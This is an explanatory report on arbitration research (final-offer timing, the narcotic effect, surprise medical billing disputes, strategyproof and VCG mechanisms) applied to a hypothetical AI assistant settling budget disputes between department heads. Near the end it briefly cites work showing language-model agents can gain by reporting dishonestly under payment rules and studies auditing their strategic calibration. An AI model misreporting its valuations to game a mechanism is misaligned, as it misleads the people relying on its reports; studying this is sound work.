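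Baseball also differs from most laboratory tests in its timing. Players and clubs exchange their figures weeks before the hearings and can keep negotiating until then. In the experiments by Ashenfelter and colleagues and by Dickinson, the parties submitted final offers only after talks had failed.

### Final offers before or after the last talks

Dorobiala and colleagues tested whether this order matters when one party is better informed. In each of 1,530 negotiations, a claimant had either a strong or a weak claim against a payer. The claimant knew which, but the payer knew only that one claim in three was strong. The computer's fair figure averaged $3.75 for a strong claim and $1.75 for a weak one, and arbitration cost each side $0.75. The payer could make one settlement offer.

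Under conventional arbitration, 41% of negotiations ended in dispute. The rate was 56% when the parties submitted final offers after the talks, and 37% when they exchanged final offers first and then had a chance to settle. The difference between 37% and 41% is small enough to be due to chance.

Late final offers made it harder for the payer to work out what to offer. Under the conventional format, a claimant with a weak claim can expect to receive $1.75 from arbitration and to pay $0.75 in costs, so any settlement of at least $1.00 is worth accepting.

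With late final offers, a payer whose settlement offer fails should conclude that the claim is strong and submit a final offer of $2.50. A claimant with a weak claim can exploit this by refusing to settle and then asking for $3.00. The computer would choose the payer's $2.50 nine times out of ten and the claimant's $3.00 otherwise, so the claimant would receive $2.55 on average, or $1.80 after costs. The payer therefore has to offer at least $1.80 to settle even a weak claim.

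Many payers didn't realise this. With late final offers, 35% of their settlement offers were too low for a weak claimant to accept, compared with 5% under conventional arbitration. Weak claimants rejected about three quarters of these offers.

Exchanging final offers first gave the payer some information about the claim. In theory, a claimant with a strong claim asks for $5.00 and one with a weak claim usually asks for $3.00, though some bluff and ask for $5.00. The payer can then adjust the settlement offer. In the experiment, 54% of negotiations over strong claims ended in dispute when final offers came early, compared with 86% under conventional arbitration and 88% when final offers came late.

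Late final offers also seem to disadvantage the less informed party. Payers lost an average of $3.18 per round with late offers and $2.85 with early ones, although the difference was significant in only one of two statistical tests. *Bargaining and Arbitration with Asymmetric Uncertainty* (Deck and Farmer, 2007) reports a different experiment with unequal information, in which final-offer arbitration favoured the informed party. The data also suggested that this shift in the contract zone led to more disputes.

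The next table compares dispute rates under final offers with those under conventional arbitration. The gaps for Ashenfelter, Dickinson and Deck come from Dorobiala and colleagues, and the Dickinson gap covers two experiments. In the companion experiment, the informed claimant made the settlement demand instead of the payer making an offer.

| Experiment | Arbitrator | Parties learn the final offers | Final-offer dispute rate minus conventional rate |
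|---|---|---|---|
| Ashenfelter and colleagues | Computer | After talks | +10 points |
| Dickinson | Computer | After talks | +5 to +7 |
| Deck and colleagues (2007) | Computer | After talks | +12 |
| Dorobiala and colleagues | Computer | After talks | +15 |
| Companion experiment | Computer | After talks | +10 |
| Dorobiala and colleagues | Computer | Before last talks | −4 |
| Companion experiment | Computer | Before last talks | +6 |
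| Kritikos | People | During talks | −20 |

Every experiment with late final offers found more disputes than under conventional arbitration. Of the two experiments with early final offers, one found more disputes than under conventional arbitration and the other found fewer, and the differences were smaller. Early final offers therefore avoid much of the harm done by late ones, but these results don't show that they are better than conventional arbitration.

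Timing may also explain part of Kritikos's result. The arbitrators in that experiment chose between the last offers the two students had made to each other, so each student could see an offer that might become the award and still accept it. That is closer to exchanging offers early than to submitting them after the talks. But Kritikos didn't vary the timing, and the human arbitrators and the obvious equal split could each explain much of the difference.

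More experiments with human arbitrators and realistic evidence would help. In *Final Offer Arbitration With Asymmetric Evidence*, Kim, Promi and colleagues note that earlier laboratory work on final offers overwhelmingly assumed that the arbitrator's views were symmetric. They varied the strength of each side's case and found that people generally changed their behaviour in the direction theory predicts.

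### How much of the classic argument survives

Some evidence supports the premise that parties expect arbitrators to compromise, at least when the arbitrator has little information besides the offers. Kritikos's participants called in the arbitrator when the format favoured them, which suggests they thought about how their offers would affect the award.

It is less clear that this makes people concede less. The best evidence comes from one experiment, in which more people opened with high demands but then conceded at the usual pace. Dispute rates roughly tripled in experiments where chilling was impossible, so most of the increase under arbitration probably has other causes. The best-supported cause is that disputes become cheaper.

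Final-offer arbitration only partly solves the problem. It removes the reward for an extreme position when the arbitrator would otherwise split the difference. But it also requires each party to predict the other's final offer, and people are bad at this. If the parties make those predictions during the talks and get them wrong, the format can cause more disputes than it prevents.

If the heads exchange offers early, neither has to predict the other's. Suppose A and B must each submit a binding figure on Monday, see the other's figure at once, and have until Friday to settle. If A submits 38 and B submits 62, both know on Monday what they could lose. A might also learn something from B's figure, such as that B's largest project needs less computing than A had feared. If the heads shared all their information and could calculate each other's offers perfectly, exchanging them early would make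 no difference.

The parties may also waste less effort on preparing their cases. The University of Arkansas's *Arbitration Disputants Should Share Bids before Decisions on How Much to Invest* reports its economists' finding that the two sides, taken together, do best if they reveal their offers before deciding how much to spend on their cases.

Under the American Arbitration Association's default rules, the parties exchange final offers two weeks before the hearing, which leaves time to negotiate. They can agree to wait until the hearing begins, and the procedure is still called final-offer arbitration. In the experiment by Dorobiala and colleagues, that difference in timing changed the dispute rate by 19 percentage points, while the rates under early final offers and conventional arbitration differed by only 4.

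## The narcotic effect

Two department heads who divide a computing budget every quarter may be more likely to leave the decision to the assistant this quarter if they did so last quarter. Researchers call this increase the narcotic effect when the earlier use causes it.

Willard Wirtz, then the US labour secretary, gave the classic statement of the idea in 1963, when he called arbitration an "easy and habit forming release" from the duty to bargain hard (quoted in Bolton and Katok). He didn't say how the habit forms, but Hebdon and Mazerolle (2003), in *Regulating Conflict in Public Sector Labour Relations*, suggest that parties who keep using arbitration lose the ability to negotiate and come to value the arbitrator as a scapegoat for bad results. An award could also make the next one more predictable, which would leave less room for a settlement.

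### Habit, temperament and price

Pairs that have used arbitration before often use it again, but this alone doesn't show that the earlier use had any effect. Suppose 1,000 pairs of department heads each divide a budget in two successive quarters. Half are easygoing and have a 10% chance of needing the assistant in any quarter, and the other half are quarrelsome and have a 50% chance. Nothing that happens in the first quarter changes either figure.

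| | Arbitrate in first quarter | Of these, arbitrate again | Settle in first quarter | Of these, arbitrate in second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easygoing pairs | 50 | 5 | 450 | 45 |
| 500 quarrelsome pairs | 250 | 125 | 250 | 125 |
| All pairs | 300 | 130 (43%) | 700 | 170 (24%) |

Pairs that used the assistant in the first quarter are nearly twice as likely to use it in the second, because most of them were quarrelsome to begin with. The total number of pairs using it stays at 300 in each quarter.

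Now suppose all 1,000 pairs are alike, with an initial 30% chance of using the assistant to arbitrate, and that using it once raises a pair's chance to 43%. Again 300 pairs use it in the first quarter, but 339 use it in the second. A rising total is therefore a better sign of dependence, though a tight budget in the second quarter could produce the same rise.

Arbitration can also be popular without being habit-forming. If it is free and immediate, every pair might use it 80% of the time, regardless of how often they used it the quarter before. Use would be high from the start and would fall as soon as arbitration became expensive.

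To separate these explanations, researchers need to follow the same pairs through many negotiations.

### New York's police and firefighters

New York's 1967 law on public employment banned strikes and offered mediation and fact-finding, in which a neutral recommends terms that neither side has to accept. In 1974 the state added compulsory conventional arbitration for police and firefighters, as a three-year experiment. Kochan and Baderschneider studied both periods in 1978. *The Long-Haul Effects of Interest Arbitration* (Kochan, Lipsky and colleagues, 2009) reports their finding that the parties relied on the procedures more in each successive round of fact-finding, and still more in the first round under arbitration.

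The rise that looked like a narcotic effect began before anyone could obtain a binding award. If the parties had formed a habit, it was one of calling in outsiders in general.

Butler and Ehrenberg reanalysed the data in 1981 to test whether a pair's use of the procedures in earlier rounds made an impasse more likely in the next one. They tried to allow for lasting differences between pairs. They confirmed that past use made an impasse more likely in the early years, but found that it made one less likely in the later years. They guessed that the awards had disappointed the parties or that the novelty had worn off.

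*The Narcotic Effect of Impasse-Resolution Procedures* (Chelius and Extejt, 1985) refined the test and applied it to the New York data and to new data from Iowa, Indiana and Pennsylvania. The results suggest that the positive effect disappears after the first years under a new law.

New York's later record fits this. Arbitrators' awards settled 31% of police contracts and 26% of firefighter contracts in the first three years of arbitration, but only 9% and 7% from 1995 to 2007. Kochan and colleagues had to estimate how many contracts came up for negotiation in the later period, but an error in that estimate is unlikely to explain so large a fall. They have no figures for the years between, partly because a flood destroyed records in the state archives.

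A falling total doesn't rule out dependence within pairs, because when arbitration is rare, even a strong narcotic effect adds few cases. Suppose a pair has a 10% chance of arbitrating after a settlement and a 20% chance after an award. In the long run, the pair arbitrates only 11% of the time, compared with 10% if past use had no effect.

A few cities never reduced their use of arbitration. Buffalo's police and firefighters needed it nearly every time they negotiated after 1995, and Syracuse and Rochester were also heavy users. All three cities had relied heavily on fact-finding and arbitration in the law's early years. They may have become dependent on arbitration, but they also resemble the quarrelsome pairs in the example. Kochan and colleagues see a link between heavy use and fiscal distress, which can last for decades and make every negotiation difficult.

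### Canadian teachers, police and hospitals

Neelin's *An Empirical Study of Dispute Resolution Under an Arbitration System* examined contracts between school boards and teachers in British Columbia, who had used arbitration for 35 years. It found that whether they used arbitration depended strongly on whether they had used it before. According to *The impact of sleep restriction on interpersonal conflict resolution* (Dickinson, McEvoy and Bruner, 2021), Neelin, who later published as Janet Currie, reported in 1989 that using arbitration made a board and its teachers at least 10% more likely to use it in the next round.

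In a second examination, *Is Arbitration Addictive?*, Currie and Farber (1992) found only weak evidence of dependence among the teachers and none in a laboratory bargaining experiment. They concluded that using arbitration doesn't by itself create dependence, either by making the arbitrator more predictable or by changing how the parties see each other. If the teachers were dependent, the cause had to be something the experiment left out. For example, laboratory bargainers have no members to answer to, so they don't need a scapegoat.

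Use of arbitration can change quickly for reasons other than habit, as it did in British Columbia. In 1971 teachers and school boards there adopted a formula that tied teachers' raises to private-sector pay, and only about 3% of negotiations ended in dispute. The boards thought the resulting raises too generous and refused to use the formula again, and in 1972 the dispute rate was over 60%. Habit can't explain this jump, because almost nobody had used arbitration the year before.

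The best field evidence for a narcotic effect comes from Ontario. Campolieti and Riddell (2019), in *Interest arbitration and the narcotic effect*, followed police, firefighter and hospital contracts from 1981 to 2012, a much longer period than earlier studies covered. Their statistical model includes a separate underlying tendency to arbitrate for each bargaining pair, and accounts for the influence of that tendency on the pair's first recorded contract. They found a narcotic effect in all three sectors, although average use of arbitration differed greatly between them.

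Models of this kind usually treat a pair's underlying tendency toward disputes as fixed, but over three decades it probably changes. A combative union president or a run of tight budgets could produce several disputes in a row, and the model might count the cluster as dependence on arbitration.

Hebdon and Mazerolle also report signs of dependence in Ontario, where unions that did more of their bargaining under compulsory arbitration had higher dispute rates. But this finding compares different unions, so it can't show that using arbitration changed any of them.

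### Bolton and Katok's redefinition

All these studies treat a link between past and present disputes as a sign that arbitration has changed the parties. Bolton and Katok noticed that this assumes history wouldn't matter without arbitration. Yet a 1980 study of American manufacturing by Reder and Neumann found that unions and employers with more experience of each other had fewer strikes. They attributed this to "protocols", shared conventions that the parties develop for settling recurring questions. If bargainers normally get better at settling, researchers have to compare their progress with and without an arbitrator.

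Bolton and Katok made this comparison in a laboratory. They had 25 pairs of students bargain without an arbitrator and another 25 with one. Each pair divided 100 chips in each of 12 rounds. Both students proposed a division at the same time. If the proposals didn't match, each student saw the other's and either accepted it or insisted on their own. A dispute occurred only if both insisted.

In a dispute, each of the two students got nothing if there was no arbitrator and about 45 chips if there was one. To set the award, a computer drew a number from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5.4. Each student got the smaller of that number and 100 minus that number. A draw of 56, for instance, gave each of them 44 chips. The students could see from a list of 100 past awards that an equal split was better than arbitration.

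| | Disputes, rounds 1–6 | Disputes, rounds 7–12 | Fall in percentage points | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arbitrator | 18.0% | 6.7% | 11.3 | 63% |
| Arbitrator | 36.7% | 22.0% | 14.7 | 40% |

Pairs with and without an arbitrator both learned to settle. A researcher who saw only the pairs with an arbitrator would have seen disputes become less common with experience, and might have called this a negative narcotic effect, as Butler and Ehrenberg did. But these pairs seemed to learn more slowly than the pairs without one, so Bolton and Katok redefined the narcotic effect as slower learning. By their definition, a pair can use arbitration less every year and still be under a narcotic effect, if it would have learned faster without an arbitrator.

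The students' proposals suggest how this happens. In both groups, the first proposals were about 20 chips apart. Bolton and Katok estimate that each past dispute brought later proposals about nine chips closer without an arbitrator, but only about two chips closer with one. Unlike students who had received 45 chips, those who had just lost everything had a strong reason to ask for less next time.

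Whether learning was slower with an arbitrator depends on the measure. The dispute rate fell by more percentage points with an arbitrator than without, but by a smaller proportion because it started much higher. Bolton and Katok accept that these proportions are a crude measure and rely mainly on a statistical model. In the model, each past dispute lowers the chance of another by 16 percentage points without an arbitrator and 10 with one. This difference was statistically significant in two of the model's three versions.

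That model exaggerates how much people learn from disputes because it compares each round with the pair's own average over all 12 rounds. If a pair has two disputes and both happen early by chance, the later rounds look unusually peaceful compared with that average, as if the pair had learned to settle. Even if all pairs were identical, never learned anything, and had their group's average dispute rate in every round, the model would show each past dispute lowering the chance of another by about 20 percentage points without an arbitrator and 16 with one.

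Part of the difference between the groups could therefore be a statistical artefact. The fall in disputes in both groups doesn't depend on the model, and the gap in how fast the proposals converged is harder to explain as an artefact because it is much larger.

### When an arbitrator arrives later

Bolton and Katok also ran four conditions in which 106 pairs bargained for six rounds without an arbitrator and then six with one. The arbitrators differed in what they awarded.

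| Arbitrator in rounds 7–12 | Disputes before | Disputes after |
|---|---|---|
| Gives each side about 45 of 100 chips | 20% | 40% |
| Gives each side about 40 of 100 chips | 12% | 22% |
| Divides all 100 chips, 50–50 on average | 13% | 44% |
| Divides all 100 chips, 65–35 on average | 14% | 67% |

The dispute rate jumped in every condition. With awards of about 45 chips each, it was at least as high as among the pairs who had an arbitrator from the first round. Settling on their own for six rounds does not seem to have made the students any less likely to end up in disputes once an arbitrator was available.

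The rate also depended on what the arbitrator offered. It was lower when both sides could expect five fewer chips, and much higher when one side could expect 65 chips instead of 50. Past use of arbitration was the same in each case, so these differences are responses to payoffs.

### Bargaining without enough sleep

Dickinson and colleagues tested whether tiredness strengthens the narcotic effect. They randomly assigned volunteers to spend a week trying to sleep either five to six or eight to nine hours a night, and checked their sleep with wrist sensors. The 233 people who finished then bargained in fixed pairs for ten rounds. In the first five rounds, a dispute left both with nothing. In the last five, a computer settled disputes by final-offer arbitration at no charge.

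Pairs with more past disputes tended to have fewer new ones when disputes were costly, but more under arbitration. Each sleep-restricted member of a pair roughly doubled the effect under arbitration. Dickinson and colleagues suggest that bargaining takes more mental effort than leaving the decision to someone else, and that tired people are less willing to make that effort.

The link between past and present disputes could again arise because some pairs are more quarrelsome than others, since the main estimates don't give each pair its own baseline. The sleep result is more reliable because who slept less was random, but it shows only that tiredness made a pair's history a better predictor of its next dispute. That could also happen without any habit forming, if tiredness made some pairs quarrelsome and left others unaffected.

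### Millions of medical bills

The United States has used final-offer arbitration on a very large scale since April 2022. Under the No Surprises Act, a patient treated by a doctor outside their insurer's network no longer receives an unexpected bill for the difference. Instead, the doctor and the insurer negotiate the payment, and if they can't agree, either can take the case to an arbitrator.

Federal officials expected about 17,000 disputes a year, according to *The No Surprises Act IDR Process* by Hoadley, Watts and colleagues. The 2025 total was about 150 times that. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) reports 1,186,812 disputes in the first half of the year and 1,372,563 in the second in its *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files*. By June 2026, the total since the system opened had passed 5.1 million, according to the law firm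 King & Spalding.

The payoffs explain most of the yearly rise in use, although a narcotic effect would produce the same pattern. Doctors, hospitals and other providers filed 99.9% of the disputes in the first half of 2025. They won 81% of decided cases in 2023, 85% in 2024, 88% in the first half of 2025 and 85% in the second half. The winning offer was usually above the official benchmark, which is meant to represent the insurer's median rate for doctors in its network. The median award for HaloMD, the most active filer, was about nine times the benchmark in early 2025.

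Filing is cheap compared with such awards. Until June 2026, each party paid the government $115 per dispute. Leaving aside the arbitrator's fee, a provider with an 85% chance of winning could expect to gain by filing whenever the two offers were more than about $135 apart. Sidley's *US Government Finalizes No Surprises Act Independent Dispute Resolution Operations Rule* (2026) reports that the government has since cut its charge to $15, which lowers that threshold to about $18. Arbitrators' fees are unchanged and still matter for small bills. Hoadley and colleagues put total fees for the first half of 2025 at $844 million, or roughly $700 per dispute filed.

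The filers also look like a few businesses expanding a profitable activity, not bargainers who have gradually lost the ability to settle. HaloMD, which specialises in arbitration, accounted for 1% of the claims filed in 2023 and 22% of disputes by the second quarter of 2025. Ten filers brought 66% of all cases in the second half of that year.

Virginia offers a rough comparison. Its own arbitration system handled 252 cases in the year to May 2025, and providers won 45% of them. Over about the same period, the federal system received more than 34,000 cases from Virginia. An insurer that is suing several providers drew attention to this contrast. The two systems also cover different claims, so the difference in payoffs may not be the only cause. Texas's state system received more than 500,000 cases in a year, though about two thirds settled before arbitration.

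Past use may still have contributed, because a provider that wins its first few cases learns that arbitration pays and files more. This fits the definition of a narcotic effect, since earlier use causes later use, but the provider is responding to accurate information. A company that had read the published win rates would file for the same reason, even if it had never filed before.

The insurers' behaviour is harder to explain. They often base their offers on the benchmark, even though the winning offer exceeded it in 87% of cases and they could avoid many disputes by offering more. They may be over-optimistic, or they may fear that higher offers would raise the rates they pay elsewhere.

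A better test would make arbitration less rewarding and see whether filers return to negotiating. Filers who had become dependent on arbitration would keep filing at a loss for some time. The lower fee can't provide this test because it makes filing more attractive. The detailed data listed in CMS's *Independent dispute resolution reports* also run only to the end of 2025, before the fee was lowered.

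### Colleagues who share an AI

The assistant that A and B share is free and answers within a minute. None of these studies used an AI that weighs people's arguments, so the claims below about the two heads are inferences.

The heads would probably use the assistant heavily from the first week because it would cost them nothing. In Bolton and Katok's experiment, disputes were nearly twice as common when arbitration cost each side about five chips as when it cost about ten. Their organisation shouldn't take heavy early use as a sign of dependence, because free access alone would produce it.

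If the assistant had a narcotic effect, the heads would fail to learn how to settle disputes themselves. Without the assistant, they might work out after a few painful quarters that whoever has the earlier deadline gets the extra units. That rule is a protocol in Reder and Neumann's sense, and the heads could use it for years. With the assistant, a failed negotiation does them almost no harm, so they have little reason to look for a protocol. They would notice that they lacked one only when the assistant was unavailable, or when they disagreed about something it had no authority to decide.

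The assistant could also help the heads learn. Bolton and Katok's awards were random, so the students could not learn from them how to divide the chips. If the assistant gives reasons and always favours the earlier deadline, the heads could adopt the rule after a few decisions and stop asking. British Columbia's salary formula worked in a similar way for one year, and arbitration almost disappeared. This suggests an assistant that gives clear, consistent reasons would create less dependence than one that only announces a number.

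An assistant's speed may matter as much as its price. A New York police contract lasted 2.8 years on average, so a union and employer that negotiated for a decade had only three or four chances to form a habit of using arbitration. Team heads who share an assistant could bring it ten disagreements in a month, often late in the day, when they are tired and an immediate answer is most attractive. Each might also find it convenient to tell a disappointed team that the assistant had decided.

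If only one head keeps going to the assistant, the likelier explanation is that this head gains by it. Suppose B refers every disagreement and usually gets more than A had offered. B is then behaving like the medical providers, and the organisation should check whether A's offers are too low or the assistant favours B. Dependence is more plausible if both heads keep referring disputes they could easily have settled themselves, and neither gains by it.

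The most useful experiment would take the assistant away. Bolton and Katok, and later Dickinson and colleagues, introduced an arbitrator partway through their experiments, but neither team removed one. An organisation could give the assistant to a random half of its pairs of department heads for six months, then withdraw it and compare how often the two halves settle. Random assignment would spread the quarrelsome pairs evenly between the halves. If both halves then settled 80% of their disagreements, the pairs with the assistant had used it heavily because it was easier than negotiating. If those pairs settled only 65% while the others settled 80%, relying on the assistant had weakened their ability or willingness to negotiate.

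## Getting truthful information from opposed parties

The quality of the assistant's decisions depends on what the heads tell it, however often they use it. The assistant needs facts that only the heads know, such as the likely delay to B's largest project, but a head who admits such a fact risks losing computing.

A rule is strategyproof if no party can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Economists have found some strategyproof rules, but they have also proved that, under broad conditions, the only ones that exist are unattractive. Since 2020, computer scientists have applied these results to AI systems that learn from several people.

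### Averaging two requests

Suppose A and B share a computing cluster, and the assistant must decide what percentage of it to reserve for overnight jobs. Unlike in the budget dispute, each head has a preferred figure and does worse the further the decision is from it. A wants 40 percent and B wants 90. The assistant asks both heads for their preferred figures and takes the average.

If both are honest, the result is 65. B can do better by asking for 100, which raises the result to 70. A responds by asking for 0, and the result falls to 50. B would still prefer a higher result and A a lower one, but they can't ask for more than 100 or less than 0, so the result stays at 50.

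The same thing happens if B's favourite is 60. If both asked honestly, A would again have a reason to ask for less and B to ask for more, until they ask for 0 and 100 and the result is 50. The assistant receives the same two numbers in both cases, so it can't tell whether B wants 60 or 90.

Neither party can gain by misstating what it wants if the assistant announces a fixed figure in advance, say 50, and then picks the median of that figure and the two requests. If A asks for 40 and B for 90, the result is 50. It would still be 50 if B asked for 100, and if B asked for less than 50, the result would fall further from what B wants. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that median rules like this are strategyproof when everyone has a single favourite outcome and likes others less the further they are from it on either side.

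The result is the same as under averaging, but the assistant now knows that the heads want 40 and 90. It can't use that knowledge to choose 65, because the heads would go back to exaggerating if they expected it to.

The median rule doesn't help with the computing budget, where the assistant has to find out what the heads' teams need. The heads' honest favourites are 0 and 100 whatever the facts, so the assistant already knows them and would learn nothing by asking.

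### When exaggeration is free

In *Learning in Equilibrium Models of Arbitration*, Gibbons (1988) analysed disputes in which both parties know facts that the arbitrator doesn't. Under conventional arbitration, their requests are "cheap talk", meaning that they affect the parties only by changing what the arbitrator believes. Final offers are not cheap talk, because exaggerating one makes it less likely to win. Requests under conventional arbitration would not be cheap talk either if they had to match the parties' last offers in bargaining, because the other side could have accepted those offers.

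Cheap talk can convey no information at all. If the assistant expects the heads' requests to be meaningless, it ignores them, and the heads then have no reason to make them meaningful. Gibbons proved that this can't happen under final offers in the same model. The parties base their offers partly on what they know about the case, so the arbitrator can always learn something from the midpoint of the offers.

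Conventional arbitration can still reveal all the facts in this model, because heads A and B know the same ones. If their accounts disagree, the assistant can compare them with its own investigation and rule heavily against the head whose account looks less plausible. Neither head gains by lying while the other is honest, and the assistant can impose the right figure once it knows the facts.

Under final offers, the assistant may know the right figure but be unable to impose it. Suppose both heads know that 45 is right, and the assistant's estimate has a standard deviation of 10. Risk-neutral heads would offer 32.5 and 57.5, as far apart as when they could only guess the fair figure. The assistant could work out from the midpoint that 45 is right, but it would have to choose 32.5 or 57.5.

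Gibbons's model gives another explanation for Farber and Bazerman's finding that arbitrators give more weight to offers that are close together. Well-informed parties can better predict what the arbitrator will find, so their offers are closer together. Their offers also deserve more weight because they reflect better information.

These results assume that the parties are risk-neutral and share the same information, and that the arbitrator can investigate independently but can't commit to a decision rule in advance. The conventional result depends most on the shared information. If only B knows about the delay to B's project, A can't contradict B's account. And since B wants more computing whatever the truth is, the assistant can't learn anything from B's word alone. Under the rule, even a small disagreement also counts as a sign that someone is lying, although real department heads can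 disagree honestly.

*Final-Offer Arbitration Under Incomplete Information* concludes that when each party has its own private information, awards are only "crudely responsive" to the merits, though final-offer arbitration should cost less to run than procedures that try to extract every fact.

Final offers can also make the parties more secretive with each other. As *Bargaining with Voluntary Transmission of Private Information* points out, a party that shares what it knows during talks helps its opponent write a better final offer. This danger arises mainly when final offers come after the talks, the order that led to more disputes in Dorobiala and colleagues' experiment.

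### New Jersey changes its format

In theory, then, an arbitrator learns more from final offers but can make better use of what they know in the conventional format. *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, by Kong, Silveira and Tang, estimates which effect matters more in practice. In 1996 New Jersey made conventional arbitration the default for police and firefighters, because of a perception that final offers led to awards that favoured unions. The paper compares final-offer cases from 1978 to 1995 with conventional cases from 1996 to 2000.

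In the model, the parties and the arbitrator each have an imprecise idea of the ideal raise under the criteria in state law, and the arbitrator also learns about it from the offers. The model was fitted to the final-offer cases and then used to predict what would have happened if the later cases had used final offers too.

The actual offers in the later cases were more than twice as far apart as the model predicted final offers would be. Final offers also conveyed information that was more than twice as precise. Yet the conventional awards were closer to the ideal raise, so the arbitrator's freedom to choose any figure helped more than the better information did.

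This conclusion depends heavily on the model, because nobody can observe the ideal raise. If arbitrators' views of a good award changed after 1996 in ways the model doesn't capture, the comparison could be wrong. But the comparison suggests that reducing exaggeration is not enough to make a format better. Australia chose final offers in 2021 for disputes between news outlets and platforms such as Facebook and Google. According to Kong and colleagues, the head of the country's competition regulator said the main advantage was that "it stops ambit claims", meaning inflated demands.

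### The cost of persuasion

Exaggerating usually costs a party something, because it has to make its claim believable. *Conventional versus Final-Offer Arbitration* (Fluet and Gabuthy, 2014) assumes that this cost rises with the square of the exaggeration and can differ between the parties. In the model, only the two parties know the right figure, but the arbitrator knows each party's cost of exaggerating and uses it to correct for the exaggeration.

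Suppose the right budget figure is 45 and B writes much more persuasively than A. To exaggerate by 10 units, A has to spend effort worth 8 units, while B spends effort worth only half a unit. Their formulas then give these results:

| | Conventional | Final-offer |
|---|---|---|
| A's claim | 40 | 39.1 |
| B's claim | 65 | 50.9 |
| Award | 45 | 39.1 (94% of the time) or 50.9 |
| Total effort, in units | 4.0 | 2.9 |

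Under the conventional format, the assistant expects B to exaggerate more, so it puts 80% of the weight on A's claim and 20% on B's, which gives exactly 45. The exaggerations don't help either head, but neither can safely stop exaggerating. If B honestly claimed 45, the assistant would still correct for exaggeration and award 41.

Final offers save about one unit of effort, mostly because B exaggerates much less. But the award is always 5.9 units from the right figure, and it favours A by 5.2 units on average. Final offers are better in this example only if an error of 5.9 units matters less than the effort saved. If the heads were equally persuasive, they would exaggerate equally under both formats and only the final-offer award would be wrong.

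The conventional result no longer holds if the assistant misjudges how persuasive the heads are. If it always took the midpoint, B would claim 95, A would claim about 42, and the award would be about 68. Fluet and Gabuthy also consider only equilibria in which the arbitrator's weights stay constant, and they require the conventional award to lie between the two claims.

Making exaggeration easier can increase the total effort that goes into it. If a writing tool halved the effort needed for any given exaggeration, both heads would exaggerate twice as much and their total effort would double. Under the conventional format, the award would stay at 45 as long as the assistant knew about the tool.

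### Side payments

*Optimal Arbitration* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2013) compares the formats when both parties have private information. Conventional arbitration is optimal if utility is transferable, meaning one party can compensate the other with something worth as much to the recipient as to the giver. Final-offer arbitration is optimal if utility isn't transferable and the parties' interests are "not too aligned". A's and B's interests in the budget dispute are not too aligned, so the choice of format depends on whether they can make side payments.

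Department heads can't usually pay each other cash, but they might trade computing from a later quarter, a few weeks of an engineer's time, or internal credits. Whatever they trade has to be something that both heads value and can spare. If A has no spare engineers and the organisation may abolish the credits next year, the result for transferable utility doesn't apply.

The result also assumes that the parties can't walk away. Balzer and Schneider (2019), in *Belief Management and Optimal Arbitration*, note that this line of research ignores the option to refuse arbitration. In their framework, either party can veto it, so the arbitrator has to offer each at least what it could expect without arbitration. A failed arbitration can also change how the parties fight afterwards, because of what they learn about each other during it. Assuming that neither party can refuse is reasonable for A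 and B, because their organisation has made the assistant's decision final, but not for two companies that chose a shared assistant themselves.

Charging each party for the loss its report causes the other can encourage honest reports. Suppose each head's loss from the overnight decision, in credits, is the squared distance between the result and the head's preferred result, divided by 100. The assistant averages the requests and charges each head for the other's loss. With honest requests of 40 and 90, the result is 65, and each head loses 6.25 credits and pays another 6.25. If B, who prefers 90, asked for 100, the result would be 70. B's own loss would fall to 4, but the charge would rise to 9, leaving B worse off by half a credit.

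This is an example of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. One head's charges must not go to the other, because B, for example, could then gain by overstating the harm from A's request. The charges could instead go into a pool for other teams.

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies VCG payments to systems that learn people's costs from their feedback. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that the mechanism can fail when language models do the reporting. VCG relies on each participant having one true valuation, but a model's valuation can depend on its prompt. For any payment rule, there is some assignment of prompts under which a model does better by reporting dishonestly.

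This could matter if A and B sent AI agents to report for them. But the theorem shows only that such prompts exist, not that they are common. A head with a stable valuation who has to pay the charges would still have a reason to instruct the agent carefully.

Audits can strengthen payments like these. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines a VCG-style charge with occasional checks, in a setting where language-model agents compete for a few places by reporting how relevant they are. The assistant could compare some of the heads' claims with usage logs. If an undetected false claim would gain B 4 units and the assistant checks one claim in ten, the penalty must exceed 36 units to deter B. If it checks half, a penalty of just over 4 units is enough.

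Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's *Decision Rules for Experts with Opposing Interests* studies a decision-maker who consults two opposed experts and can't pay them. It shows that the decision-maker can take the same fixed action whenever the experts give a pair of recommendations that should not occur in equilibrium. An expert then can't steer the decision by choosing how to contradict the other.

### Choosing the default outcome

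When the parties can refuse arbitration, a default outcome applies if they do. Anbarci and Celik (2025), in *Ideal Default for Resolving Disputes Efficiently*, show that making this default unpleasant so that the parties will agree to take part can backfire. They consider disputes such as child custody, where each parent privately prefers a certain division of the child's time and may accept money in exchange for a different one.

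Suppose the organisation announces that the overnight share will be 0 unless both heads accept arbitration. This would not threaten a head whose favourite is 5. Because favourites are private, a head who wants 40 could pretend to want 5 and demand compensation for taking part. Anbarci and Celik prove that the ideal default maximises the total payoff of the types of party least willing to give it up.

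If losses depend on the squared distance, as in the credit example, exactly one default makes efficient arbitration possible: the figure the organisation would choose if it knew only the average favourites. If each head's favourite is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, that default is 50. If the heads turn out to want 40 and 90, the assistant chooses 65 and B pays A 3.75 credits. B pays because B's favourite is further than A's from what the other head was expected to want.

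With a default of 50, every type of head expects to do at least as well under arbitration as by refusing. If the default were 40 instead, a head whose favourite was 40 would lose nothing by refusing but expect to lose half a credit by taking part. Both heads might be in that position, and the assistant couldn't compensate both using only payments between them.

This result depends on the squared losses. Anbarci and Celik prove that no default permits efficient arbitration for a class of lopsided preferences, in which overshooting a party's favourite hurts more than undershooting it, or the reverse. Their model also requires the parties' favourites to be independent of each other and the default to be one of the possible outcomes, any of which could be a party's favourite. It therefore doesn't cover threats that nobody could welcome, such as shutting down the cluster.

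### Machines that learn from several people

In an assistance game, a machine acts for a person but has to learn from their behaviour what they want. A person who is the machine's only principal has an incentive to teach it well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people. The machine tries to maximise their total payoff while each person cares only about their own, so any of them might gain by misleading it.

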